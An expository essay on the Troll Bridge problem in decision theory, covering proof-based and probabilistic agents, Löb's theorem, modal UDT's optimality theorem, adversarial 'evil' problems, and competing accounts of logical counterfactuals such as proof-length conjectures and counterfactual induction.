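Demski conceded that predicting poor play after a poor-looking move makes perfect sense, and that the reasoning at Troll Bridge also makes sense if it is as similar as he had suggested. He still held that the inference is bad if the prediction of poor play is the whole reason the move looked poor, but admitted that he had no natural example of anyone reasoning that way. His opponent had described Troll Bridge as a rare case in which an agent can prove, before thinking through the consequences of acting, that it would be insane to act.

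Demski could see that the agent at the bridge might have an independent reason to think that crossing is dumb. The agent knows that it can't prove the bridge safe and that it never takes risks, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic. He said he could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent is closer to the sane case than to the crazy one. He thought the reasoning was completely wrong only for an agent that weighs probabilities, because such an agent could cross as a calculated risk.

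This is a large concession, and it seems right to me. Timmy, Johnny and Spike have a hidden fault that influences which move they make, and the move reveals the fault. The proof-based agent is in the same position with respect to inconsistency. The concession doesn't settle whether an agent should count revealing a fault as a consequence of its action. Spike has good reason to, because Timmy will still vote on the next move.

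### Problems built to defeat a theory

Demski was more willing to call Troll Bridge too hard than to call the agent's reasoning perfectly reasonable. If every decision theory faces some problem that is too hard for it, failing Troll Bridge may be nothing to worry about.

A reader of *Troll Bridge* tried to show that a suitable troll could stop any agent from crossing, however the agent reasons about consequences. In a simplified form, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves that crossing gives −10. If PA does prove this, any agent that crosses meets the troll's condition and gets −10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing gives −10.

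Demski replied that this troll begs the question, because it punishes everyone who doesn't judge actions by what is provable about them. He thinks a troll should test a theory by a standard that the theory's own supporters accept. Someone who wants agents to act on proofs, for example, should agree that it's bad to reason in an inconsistent system. A simpler reply is that this troll blows up the bridge under every agent that crosses, including the program that crosses without thinking. No agent could have done better than to stay off, so refusing to cross isn't a failure.

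Supporting the defence requires a problem where the theory under attack does badly and some other agent does well. The LessWrong user drnickbone described a way to build one for any target decision theory. The problem computes what the target would do when faced with this same problem. An agent that does the same gets the second-best payoff, and an agent that does anything else gets the best. The target therefore never gets the best payoff, but a trivial program that always takes some other action does.

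These problems are known as "evil" problems, but they are fair in one important sense, because the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it decided. A problem that took money from every agent with a certain source code would not be fair in this sense.

Fallenstein made the idea exact in provability logic. For two actions, let a stand for "the agent takes action 1". A decision problem then has one formula for each payoff, which may contain a, and exactly one of these formulas must be true. The problem is provably extensional if GL proves, for any two agents a and b,

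(a ↔ b) → (a and b get the same payoff).

Two agents that do the same thing always get the same payoff when a occurs only outside the boxes in the payoff formulas, because this follows from propositional logic. It can fail when a occurs inside a box. The sentences 0=0 and ¬□⊥ are both true, but PA proves only the first. A payoff that depends on what PA can prove about the agent can therefore differ between two agents that do the same thing.

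Let b be the sentence "the target takes action 1". The two payoffs in the evil problem are:

- 10 if a ↔ b is false,
- 5 if a ↔ b is true.

The sentence b has to describe what the target does on a problem whose definition contains b. This apparent circularity is harmless because a decision theory, as Fallenstein defines it, refers to the payoffs only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable b exists. The target always matches itself, so for the target the payoff is 5 whatever it does. To find b, we therefore only need to know what the target does in a universe that always pays 5.

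Take modal UDT in PA as the target, and let it check action 1 before action 2. It starts by looking for an action that provably gives 10. As the payoff is always 5, PA can prove this only about an action that it refutes. The levels from the first section show the result:

| Level | What the target does | Payoff for action 1 | Payoff for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | action 2 | 10 | 5 |
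| 2 and above | action 1 | 5 | 10 |

At level 0 everything counts as provable, so the target takes the first action it checks. At level 1 it "proves" that it won't take action 2, so it "proves" that action 2 gives 10 and takes that action. From level 2 on, PA refutes neither action, and the target finds that action 1 gives 5 and takes it. So in reality the target gets 5, while a program that always returns 2 gets 10.

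Once we have found b, the problem no longer changes with the agent. It compares a with a fixed sentence, and a occurs only outside the boxes, so the problem is provably extensional.

In this version, the target could escape by choosing at random if the universe has no access to the outcome of its random choice. But drnickbone's original post covers that case with a version that offers three or more actions and gives the reward for whichever one the target is least likely to take. With three actions, the target takes the rewarded one at most a third of the time, while a program that always takes it gets the reward every time.

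### The optimality theorem

The evil problems show that no single agent of this kind does best on every extensional problem. Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is nevertheless optimal in a weaker sense.

By the optimality theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a number n such that modal UDT gets the best payoff any agent can get when it searches for proofs in PA+n or any stronger PA+m.

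Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for bounded proofs. For each problem, the first version in provability logic added to PA a special axiom stating the true payoff of every action. Fallenstein and a colleague named Marcello then noticed that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace these axioms for all problems.

The proof goes in four steps.

1. In an extensional problem, each action has one true payoff, which is what a program gets if it always takes that action. Such a program's behaviour is fixed, so the statement of its payoff contains no variables.
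2. Every variable-free sentence of provability logic has the same truth value at all levels from some point on, and this is its true value. Choose n large enough for all the statements in step 1. PA+n ignores the levels below n, so it proves the true payoff of every such program.
3. The problem is provably extensional. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes an action, it gets the same payoff as the program that always takes it. With step 2, PA+n proves the true payoff of each of the agent's own actions.
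4. Modal UDT goes through the payoffs from best to worst. It must stop by the time it reaches the best true payoff, because PA+n proves that some action gives it. It can't stop earlier at a better one. If it did, it would take an action that PA+n proves to give that better payoff, and since PA+n is sound, it would receive more than any action really gives.

Fallenstein checked that the theorem also holds for the agent with an explicit chicken rule.

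The theorem is compatible with the evil problems because it gives a suitable n for each problem, while an evil problem is built to defeat an agent whose n is already fixed. In the example above, the target reasons in PA and gets 5. PA+2 excludes levels 0 and 1, so it proves that the target takes action 1 and that action 2 gives 10. Modal UDT in PA+2 therefore takes action 2 and gets 10. This agent has its own evil problem, which a still stronger agent can solve, and so on without end.

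On this view, the agent loses in each case because it doesn't know some true statement of arithmetic, and it would do as well as any other agent if it did. No system of axioms that a program can use proves all such truths, so the demand for an agent that never loses can't be met.

### Which problems the theorem covers

Troll Bridge fits this account very well. With c for "the agent crosses", the payoffs are:

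- 10 if c ∧ ¬□⊥,
- −10 if c ∧ □⊥,
- 0 if ¬c.

Troll Bridge is provably extensional because c never appears inside any of its boxes. The true payoff of crossing is 10, and it is 10 at every level from 1 on, so the theorem applies with n = 1. This agrees with the earlier calculation for an agent reasoning in PA+1. Each stronger troll gives another extensional problem with its own n.

In Fallenstein's own problem, by contrast, the penalty for action 1 depends on whether PA proves that the agent won't take it, so a appears inside a box in the payoff formulas, as □¬a. Fallenstein thought the problem was probably not provably extensional, but had not tried to prove this.

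PA can't prove that the payoff depends only on the action, because two agents can take the same action at level 1 and get different payoffs. One agent always takes action 1, and the other takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent. In reality PA is consistent, so both take action 1 and get 10. Both also take action 1 at level 1. The first agent gets 10 there, since PA doesn't "prove" that it avoids action 1. The second agent avoids action 1 at level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, so at level 1 PA "proves" that it won't take action 1, and the agent gets 0.

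The theorem therefore doesn't cover this problem, and its conclusion is also false for some agents. As the previous section showed, consistency axioms never help modal UDT here if it checks action 2 first. This is odd because no agent ever actually incurs the penalty, so the payoff does depend only on the action. However, PA doesn't prove that the payoff depends only on the action.

### Replacing the agent or changing its action

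Fallenstein expected the reply that every agent has evil problems and that an agent sometimes needs a stronger theory, and answered that this reply confuses two comparisons. The first is with what a different agent would get in the same problem, and the second is with what the same agent would have got if it had taken a different action. The optimality theorem and the claim that the target loses on its evil problem both concern different agents.

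If the target agent in the evil problem had taken action 2 instead of action 1, the problem's computation of the target's action would also have returned 2. The two would still have matched, and the payoff would still have been 5. PA proves exactly this about the target. A different agent gets 10, but the target could not have earned 10 by acting differently, so it has no reason to regret its choice.

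Fallenstein didn't expect an agent reasoning in PA to choose well by the second comparison in every case either. In one problem, action 1 is the good one if PA is consistent, and action 2 is the good one if it isn't. According to Fallenstein, modal UDT can prove nothing about either action, so it takes its default action.

That isn't quite right, at least for the version that checks action 1 first. If PA were inconsistent, that agent would take action 1. So if it takes action 2, PA is consistent and action 2 is the bad one. PA can prove this, but it can't prove a payoff for action 1, so the agent takes an action that it has proved to be bad. Fallenstein's point still holds, because anyone who examines what PA proves can see that the agent is missing information about action 1's payoff and may choose badly.

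In Fallenstein's problem there is no such sign, since PA proves a single payoff for each action and refutes neither action. Fallenstein had shown that in this situation modal UDT always takes the action with the highest payoff that PA proves, and here it takes 5 over 0. Yet it seems that if this agent had taken action 1, it would have got 10, because PA wouldn't have proved that it wouldn't.

Troll Bridge has the same feature, even though the optimality theorem covers it. PA proves one payoff for crossing and one for the stream, and refutes neither. For an agent reasoning in PA that checks the first-named action first, the three problems compare as follows:

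| Problem | What the agent gets | What a program that always takes the other action gets | What PA proves the agent would get from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil problem | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Troll Bridge | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Fallenstein's problem | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The last column distinguishes the three problems, which can look like cases of one misfortune because the third column is the same in every row. In the evil problem, changing the action is not like replacing the agent, because the problem contains a second computation of the agent's choice that would change too. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, and there the agent takes one box because it can see the link between its choice and the second computation.

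Troll Bridge has no second computation of the agent's choice. The troll tests PA, and PA would be the same theory whatever the agent did. The gap between 10 and −10 comes from the agent's inference that it would cross only if PA were inconsistent. The optimality theorem shows only that an agent with one more axiom would not make that inference, which doesn't justify making it.

A defender can still argue that the agent is right about itself. The same argument applies to Fallenstein's problem, since an agent with that code takes action 1 only if PA has proved that it won't. Both claims are true, but whether they excuse the agent depends on whether a true and provable "if" statement about an action is enough to tell an agent what would happen if it took that action.

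## The view that provable implication is the wrong test of consequences

Eisenstat accepts that PA proves that if his agent takes action 1, it gets 0, and that this implication is true because the agent takes action 2. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he objects to the proof's reasoning, which starts from the action and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded, because otherwise the agent would have acted differently. He calls this reasoning "causally backwards", since the search causes the action. The inference is logically valid, but he says it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1.

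The same ambiguity exists in ordinary speech. You are standing on a high ledge with no safety net below, and I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you aren't stupid, so you would jump only if there were a net, and therefore if you jumped, you would live. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, takes this kind of example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. He calls my sort of claim a causal counterfactual, which holds fixed whatever the jump doesn't causally influence, including the missing net. You instead reason backwards from the jump to what would have led to it. Nobody should rely on your claim to decide whether to jump. The agent at Troll Bridge relies on the same sort of claim when it reasons that it would cross only if PA were inconsistent, so if it crossed, the bridge would blow up.

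Eisenstat considered the reply that counterfactuals depend on what one knows. We know that PA is consistent, so for us action 1 leads to 10, but someone who reasons only in PA doesn't know this. He thought the reply would make sense if PA didn't determine the payoff of action 1. But PA proves that the payoff is 0, as if the agent could make PA inconsistent, and ignorance doesn't explain why the agent's action would be connected to PA's consistency.

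### Cutting an action from its causes

Judea Pearl's method is an exact way to avoid backward inference when the facts are physical. It uses a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. For example, low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so a falling needle is a reason to expect a storm unless you pushed it down with your finger. Pearl's method represents the push by deleting the arrow from air pressure to the needle, setting the needle to "low", and working out the effects along the remaining arrows. Soares and Fallenstein explain that causal decision theory can treat an agent's action in the same way.

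In such a diagram for Troll Bridge, one arrow runs from the consistency of PA to the result of the agent's proof search, and another runs from that result to the agent's action. Arrows also run to the payoff from both the consistency of PA and the action. If we delete the arrow into the action and set the action to "cross", PA remains consistent and the payoff is 10.

This is the answer Eisenstat and Demski expect, but we got it by choosing the arrows ourselves. In Newcomb's problem, if we cut the physical action from its causes, the prediction stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes. To get the agent to take one box, we have to change the output of its algorithm instead, and draw arrows from that output to everything that depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody knows how to draw this diagram in general. Their example is an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the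 time and the opposite otherwise. The diagram then needs one node for the algorithm and another for chance, even though no exact copy of the agent's behaviour exists. Other agents may act on a rough model of the agent without referring to its code.

A harder case arises when two agents with different code rely on the same mathematical fact. Suppose each cooperates if and only if PA proves a certain sentence S. It seems that if the first agent cooperated, the second would too, and the first agent needs to know this in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But to conclude this, we have to infer from the first agent's action that PA proves S, and then infer what the second agent does. The first inference goes backwards from an action to the proof search that caused it. Banning such inferences would give the right answer in Troll Bridge, but it would also prevent the first agent from concluding that the second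 would cooperate if it did.

Another option is to arrange mathematical facts in an order and let influence run only from earlier facts to later ones. Eisenstat is pessimistic about this. An objective order would have to place 417 × 596 = 248,532 either before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122, and he finds it absurd that there should be a fact about which comes first. He thinks an order that depends on what the agent already knows fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see whether the million is there and still has to consider how its choice bears on that. Simply putting the agent's decision first would count everything that provably follows from the decision as one of its effects, and that test fails at Troll Bridge.

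*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* suggests a simple graph for this kind of surgery, in which an arrow runs from one sentence to another if the second validly follows from the first. PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so arrows run both ways between "the agent crosses" and "PA is inconsistent", and the graph doesn't determine which to treat as the cause.

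### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

The agent is a deterministic program, so "the agent crosses" is false in the same way that 7 × 8 = 54 is false. Soares and Fallenstein use the philosophers' term "counterpossible" for a counterfactual with an impossible premise. Philosophers disagree about whether any counterpossible is false.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis hold, roughly, that a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its first half holds. If there is no possible world where the first half holds, the counterfactual is trivially true. So if there were no possible world where the agent crossed, "if the agent crossed, it would get 10" and "if the agent crossed, it would get −10" would both be true, and the agent couldn't use them to choose.

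Anyone who wants a deterministic agent to compare the consequences of its actions therefore needs some counterpossibles to be false. Some plausibly are. "If 7 × 8 were 54, 6 × 8 would be 46" sounds right, while "if 7 × 8 were 54, Paris would be in Spain" doesn't. Some philosophers account for the difference by adding impossible worlds to Lewis's theory and still asking which worlds are most similar to ours. This lets some counterpossibles be false, but it doesn't tell us which. For any impossible combination of statements there can be an impossible world where exactly those statements are true, so which counterpossibles are false depends on how we measure similarity.

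The right measure may also depend on the conversation. When a logic teacher has just derived a conclusion from some premises, it is natural to say that if the premises held, the conclusion would hold too. The agent's claim about crossing is fine in that setting, because PA proves it, but it may not be fine when the agent is choosing what to do. The philosophical debate therefore allows Eisenstat's objection, since a valid derivation doesn't have to settle what would have happened. But the debate doesn't provide a rule for constructing counterfactuals.

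### Definitions in provability logic

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, presented provable implication as a kind of "logical causality" for settings such as the natural numbers, where one fact doesn't cause another in the ordinary sense. One reader objected that the name suggested a way to work out what would follow if any given theorem were false, while the construction only helps an agent compare its own actions.

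Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* uses provable implication to evaluate what would have happened if another agent had acted differently. As a safeguard, an action counts as leading to a payoff if PA proves the implication and doesn't refute the action. This allows three possible results.

- PA proves exactly one payoff for the action and doesn't refute the action. The definition gives that payoff.
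- PA refutes the action. The definition gives no answer, because there is no model of PA in which the agent takes the action.
- PA doesn't refute the action but proves no payoff for it. The definition again gives no answer, because different models give different payoffs.

The safeguard handles the program that always returns Low, because PA refutes High and Med and the definition therefore gives no answer for them. It has no effect at Troll Bridge, where PA proves that crossing gives −10 but doesn't refute crossing, so the definition still gives −10.

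A reader named Patrick suggested also allowing true extra axioms, as long as they don't refute the action, and Fallenstein replied that it was enough to consider the consistency axioms of PA+n. This helps with the previous section's problem, in which action 1 is good if PA is consistent and action 2 is good if it isn't. For modal UDT that checks action 1 first, PA can't prove a payoff for action 1, but PA+1 proves the good payoff without refuting the action. The change doesn't affect Troll Bridge, because the agent crosses only at level 0. PA+1 excludes that level and so refutes crossing, which means the definition still uses the payoff PA proves, −10.

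One might try to detect the mistake by checking provable implication against the formal properties of ordinary causal counterfactuals. David Galles and Judea Pearl proposed three such properties, and provable implication has the first two. The first is that supposing x makes x true, which holds because x → x is a tautology. The second is that if x leads to w, then adding w to the supposition doesn't change what else x leads to. The third, which concerns loops, is that if x and w together lead to y, and x and y together lead to w, then x alone leads to y. Provable implication can violate this when x leaves open that y and w are both false.

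But Troll Bridge satisfies all three properties. Let x be "the agent crosses", w "PA is inconsistent" and y "the bridge blows up". PA proves that x implies both w and y, and the three statements are consistent with each other. So the properties don't rule out an inference from an action to its cause.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

Under Garrabrant's conjecture, ψ is a genuine consequence of φ when "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ". The idea is attractive because many spurious proofs depend on first refuting φ. If φ is the statement that a program takes an action it doesn't take, refuting it may require following the program's whole run, while the genuine consequence can often be read directly from the universe's code.

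Garrabrant proposed this as a sufficient condition, without claiming to define genuine consequences, and he deliberately left three of its terms undefined.

He left "genuine consequence" undefined, because a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory, and gave examples instead. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a genuine consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who will take only one. The other example is about 3SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. If 3SAT had a fast algorithm, so would every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is a genuine consequence whether or not such an algorithm exists.

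He left "much shorter" vague because any particular threshold would be arbitrary. He could have said only that some suitable threshold exists, but then no single pair of sentences could refute the conjecture.

He also didn't choose a particular proof system for measuring proof length. He wanted to exclude cases where PA can't prove "φ implies not ψ" but a stronger system proves it very quickly, and this quick proof is why we reject ψ.

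Eisenstat's example is close to the case Garrabrant wanted to exclude. PA can't prove that action 1 gives anything but 0, while PA+1 has a very short proof that it gives 10, which is why 10 seems right to us.

The version with a limited search is harder to dismiss because PA proves both implications in that case. When the agent searches proofs of length up to n, the misleading proof has length of order log n, while the proof that action 1 gives 10 must be longer than n. If n is a million, log n is about 20 in base 2. A program can specify a far larger n in a few symbols, for example as a tower of powers of ten, which makes the gap far larger too. A stricter threshold for "much shorter" therefore doesn't seem to help.

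### A revised conjecture

The short proof in PA+1 suggests measuring proof length in a stronger theory. Patrick LaVictoire, Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell developed this idea, which LaVictoire presented in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. For a set of axioms S, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The valuation of φ is then

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

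If S is consistent and proves φ, then ν(φ) = 1. An inconsistent S proves both φ and ¬φ, so ν(φ) depends on the lengths of their shortest proofs. For example, if the shortest proof of φ has 100 steps and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, then ν(φ) = 0.99.

For Eisenstat's universe, let S be PA together with "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". These axioms are inconsistent, since PA+1 proves that the agent takes action 2. But a derivation from them that the payoff is 10 takes only a few steps, because the code gives a payoff of 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent. A derivation that the payoff is 0 has to go through Gödel's second theorem first. So the payoff of 10 gets a valuation near 1, as it should.

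The revised conjecture is that this works for every agent and universe that provability logic can describe, if N in PA+N is large enough. LaVictoire intended it for judging an agent from outside and made no claims about an agent that chose its actions this way. He also showed that two payoffs for the same action can't both have valuations well above 2/3 if there is a short proof that the payoffs differ.

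Valuations near 0 or 1 are possible only when the shortest proof of a contradiction from S is long. If that proof has length N, every valuation lies between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2). LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but very little about what it would be like if 1+1 were 3. The measure also depends on which theorems one starts with. As one reader pointed out, mathematicians add useful results to their premises, and if Gödel's second theorem is already among them, the proof of a contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much shorter.

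Eisenstat found a counterexample to this conjecture too, in a stronger form that assumes PA is sound. Take an arithmetical statement X that has nothing to do with the decision, such that neither X nor ¬X has a short proof, even if we may assume that PA is sound. The universe and the agent are:

```
def U():
    if A() != a: return 5
    if X: return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA has a short proof of "A()=a → U()=10": return a
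    return b
```

The agent finds no such proof, since one would quickly lead to a proof of X. It therefore takes action b and gets 5. Now suppose that it takes action a:

1. By the agent's code, PA has a short proof that action a gives 10.
2. PA is sound, so action a does give 10.
3. The agent takes action a, so the payoff is 10.

This derivation is very short whether X is true or false. A derivation that the payoff is 0 would have to prove ¬X, which should have no short proof. So the revised conjecture gives a payoff of 10 for action a even when X is false and the actual payoff is 0.

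If X is a statement that every number passes some mechanical test, the counterexample also works with the weaker axiom that PA is consistent. If such an X were false, PA could prove it false by checking a number that fails the test. If the agent also took action a, PA would prove X too, and so PA would be inconsistent.

The derivation again starts from the action and infers what the agent's search must have found. One reader of LaVictoire's post at first saw nothing wrong with this, then recognised it as the reasoning that had refuted the original conjecture. The reader considered replacing the agent's code with the action wherever it appears in the universe, but this fails for different algorithms that check the same mathematical facts. The reader kept the revised conjecture as the best candidate, because connecting related algorithms seems to require some short inferences from actions back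 to mathematics. That preference is reasonable, but it means accepting that action a would settle an unrelated question about numbers. Eisenstat later said there was nothing deep about his counterexample, since it's easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate.

### Counterfactual Induction

Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time so that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. An ordinary logical inductor can give the probability of one sentence conditional on another, but it often learns that a sentence is false long before it has a proof, and gives that sentence a tiny probability. Traders can then distort probabilities conditional on the sentence very cheaply. Appel also doubts that people use conditional probabilities to reason about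 hypotheticals. Someone who wonders what a shortage of Estonian timber would do to pencil prices imagines the shortage directly, without first working out the probability of a shortage together with each price.

Appel's valuations measure how well a statement φ fits with a finite set of assumptions A, which may be inconsistent. The first attempt is the ratio

(length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A).

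If A alone leads to a contradiction in 1,000 steps, and adding φ shortens this to 10, the value of φ is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If neither φ nor ¬φ helps to derive a contradiction, both get the value 1, although their values should add up to 1. If no contradiction follows from A with or without φ, the ratio is infinity divided by infinity.

Appel therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit, and adds other conditions:

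- Statements that are equivalent given A, by propositional logic alone, have the same value.
- The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
- The assumptions A have the value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

For the upper limit, the proof in the denominator may also start from any statement that follows from A by propositional logic. One reader worried that this always makes the denominator tiny, because an inconsistent A implies a contradiction. Appel answered that only propositional consequences count, so the limit is still useful when finding the contradiction requires more than propositional logic.

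These values aren't probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every group of one, two or three of them has the value 1/2. This satisfies the conditions in the list. Each event belongs to three of the four groups of three, so under any probability distribution the probabilities of those four groups add up to 3, but their values add up to only 2. A trader who sells a share in each group at those probabilities gains 1. An inductor for these values therefore can't require its prices to obey the ordinary laws of probability.

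Appel says the conditions behave sensibly when A is consistent and prevent traders from making guaranteed profits. Appel was fairly sure suitable values always exist when A isn't contradictory by propositional logic alone, but couldn't show that the last condition is compatible with the others. Contrary to what one would expect, a statement can also have a higher value than something it implies, although the inductor's prices can avoid this.

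A larger difficulty is that the method doesn't distinguish causes from effects. A reader asked what happens if each of two statements has a short proof from the other. Appel answered that each should then have a high value given the other, if both are hard to refute. Crossing the bridge and the inconsistency of PA are related in this way. If A contains "the agent crosses" and the axioms of PA that the Troll Bridge proof uses, then A is consistent and refutes "the bridge holds", which therefore gets the value 0. Adding "PA is consistent" to A makes A inconsistent, so proof length matters again, as in the revised conjecture. But the method then seems to give the wrong payoff in Eisenstat's example with X, since the derivation of 10 is still short. Appel's construction gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but those answers aren't necessarily right.

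### The lack of a replacement

A defender of proof-based decision theory can reply that nobody has a replacement that passes every known example. The proof-based agent has an exact definition, and there are theorems about when it does well, while its critics have a diagnosis and intuitions about particular cases. When discussing the revised conjecture, Eisenstat said he knew of only one proposal that defined a causal network of logical facts and worked on even some easy examples, which was the one that puts the agent's decision first.

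This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know how the agent should reason instead. It is weaker as a defence of the agent, because a test can give wrong answers even if nobody has a better test. Still, the lack of a better test makes it harder to be sure that the answers are wrong. If no consistent account of counterfactuals agreed with our intuitions about all these cases, we would have to give up some of those intuitions, possibly including the one about Troll Bridge.

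Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists. They ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't give, and how other programs would be affected, but they aren't sure that these questions are meaningful. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* tries to do without such counterfactuals. On one alternative, there are no facts about what would have happened, and on the other, an agent that considers a different policy should also expect to have different source code. Under the second alternative, an agent at Troll Bridge could imagine being a program that crosses while PA is consistent, but it would have to treat its own source code as uncertain, even though the agent in the problem knows exactly what that code is. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski instead concludes that an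 agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones.

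## Whether uncertainty and exploration remove the problem

The proof-based agent has a reason to stay off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and it can't prove that PA is consistent. An agent that works with probabilities seems to have no such reason, because it can be almost sure that PA is consistent, accept a small risk, and cross.

Suppose the probability of an explosion is r. With payoffs of 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for the stream, the expected payoff of crossing is 10(1−r) − 10r, which is positive whenever r is below one half. If the payoff for an explosion is −0.000001 instead, the expected payoff of crossing is positive unless r exceeds about 0.9999999. Hardly anyone thinks PA is that likely to be inconsistent.

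A reader of *Troll Bridge* made this reply and added that surviving the crossing would give an agent useful outside evidence of its own consistency. Demski agreed that an agent with this evidence seems like it should cross, but argued that it doesn't.

### A probabilistic agent at the bridge

Demski's agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which values an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it. We write E[U | cross] for the expected payoff given that the agent crosses. This is undefined if the agent gives crossing probability 0, so the agent needs a separate rule for that case, and Demski uses a version of the chicken rule:

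```
def A():
    if P(cross) == 0:  return "cross"
    if P(stream) == 0: return "stream"
    if E[U | cross] > E[U | stream]: return "cross"
    return "stream"
```

The argument assumes that the agent gives probability 0 to everything PA refutes. No program could compute such probabilities, but the assumption keeps the argument short. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that P(cross) = 0, the probabilistic counterpart of crossing for a dumb reason.

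Let φ again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose □φ, that is, PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. Either P(cross) = 0, or the agent compared the two expectations and crossing came out higher.
3. If it compared them, it gave both actions positive probability. By step 1, PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10", so the agent gives that probability 0, and E[U | cross] = −10.
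4. PA also proves that the stream gives 0, so E[U | stream] = 0. Crossing therefore can't have come out higher.
5. So the agent crossed because P(cross) = 0, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is φ. Together with step 1, this gives □φ → φ.

PA can carry out this argument from the agent's code and the fact that its probabilities respect PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

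Suppose the agent also gives positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute. As with the earlier chicken rule, PA then refutes neither action, so both actions have positive probability. The agent's expectation is −10 for crossing and 0 for the stream, so it takes the stream. A program that crosses without consulting any probabilities gets 10.

The size of the loss hardly matters. The proof uses the explosion's utility only in step 4, where it has to be below 0, so the agent also refuses when that utility is −0.000001.

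Demski considered an agent that crosses when the expectations are equal, and changed the troll so that it also punishes crossing after a tie. That change seems unnecessary, because the expectations are −10 and 0 under the supposition in step 1, so the proof never involves a tie.

### Two different risks

The agent can be certain that crossing leads to an explosion and still think that PA is almost certainly consistent. Let c stand for "the agent crosses". The proof above shows that the agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0, and so only if PA refutes c. Conversely, the chicken rule makes it cross whenever PA refutes c. So c ↔ □¬c, which has the solution c ↔ □⊥, the same as for the proof-based agent.

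Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent. It then also thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cross, because it would cross exactly when PA is inconsistent. Someone who expects the agent to take the gamble uses the 1% as the risk of crossing, but EDT uses the probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses, which is 100%.

| Probability that PA is inconsistent | Payoff if the bridge blows up | Value of crossing at that risk | E[U \| cross] for the agent |
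|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | 9.8 | −10 |
| One in a million | −10 | 9.99998 | −10 |
| 1% | −0.000001 | about 9.9 | −0.000001 |

Greater confidence in PA makes the agent think it less likely to cross, but leaves its expectation for crossing unchanged.

Casper's (2020) survey of decision problems that might defeat advanced AI systems, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, includes a similar case. A safe crossing gives 1, swimming gives 0, and an explosion gives some negative amount b. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has positive expected value. Casper assumes that the agent would defy a proof about its own action, and that whenever it can prove "X implies Y", it believes Y on the supposition that X. Under these assumptions, the agent refuses to cross "regardless of their priors". It refuses even if b is −0.0001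 and its prior probability of an explosion is 0.0001, figures that give crossing an expected value of about 0.9999.

Casper's proof uses the inconsistency of the agent's logic as a step, but a shorter proof works if the agent has a single expectation for each action. Once the agent has proved that crossing gives b, it expects b from crossing. If it crossed anyway, it would do so without expecting a gain, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Unlike Demski's troll, this one also punishes a program that crosses without any beliefs. An agent that simply acted on its prior estimate would get across.

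### An old objection to EDT

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. EDT seems to advise against smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion, even though giving up smoking wouldn't remove it. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion because it leads to both the crossing and the explosion. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", partly because he was dissatisfied with the original's setup.

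EDT's supporters often answer the smoking lesion problem with the tickle defence. As Casper describes it, an agent can notice its urge to smoke and treat that urge as the evidence about the lesion. Smoking then provides no further evidence about the lesion, so the agent can smoke.

The equivalent at the bridge would be for the agent to check its own probability of crossing. If it finds that P(cross) is above 0, this rules out crossing, because PA has proved that the agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0. The agent's updated probability of crossing is then 0, so it no longer has a conditional expectation for crossing to compare with the stream's. Demski has defended EDT against objections of this kind elsewhere, but says those defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

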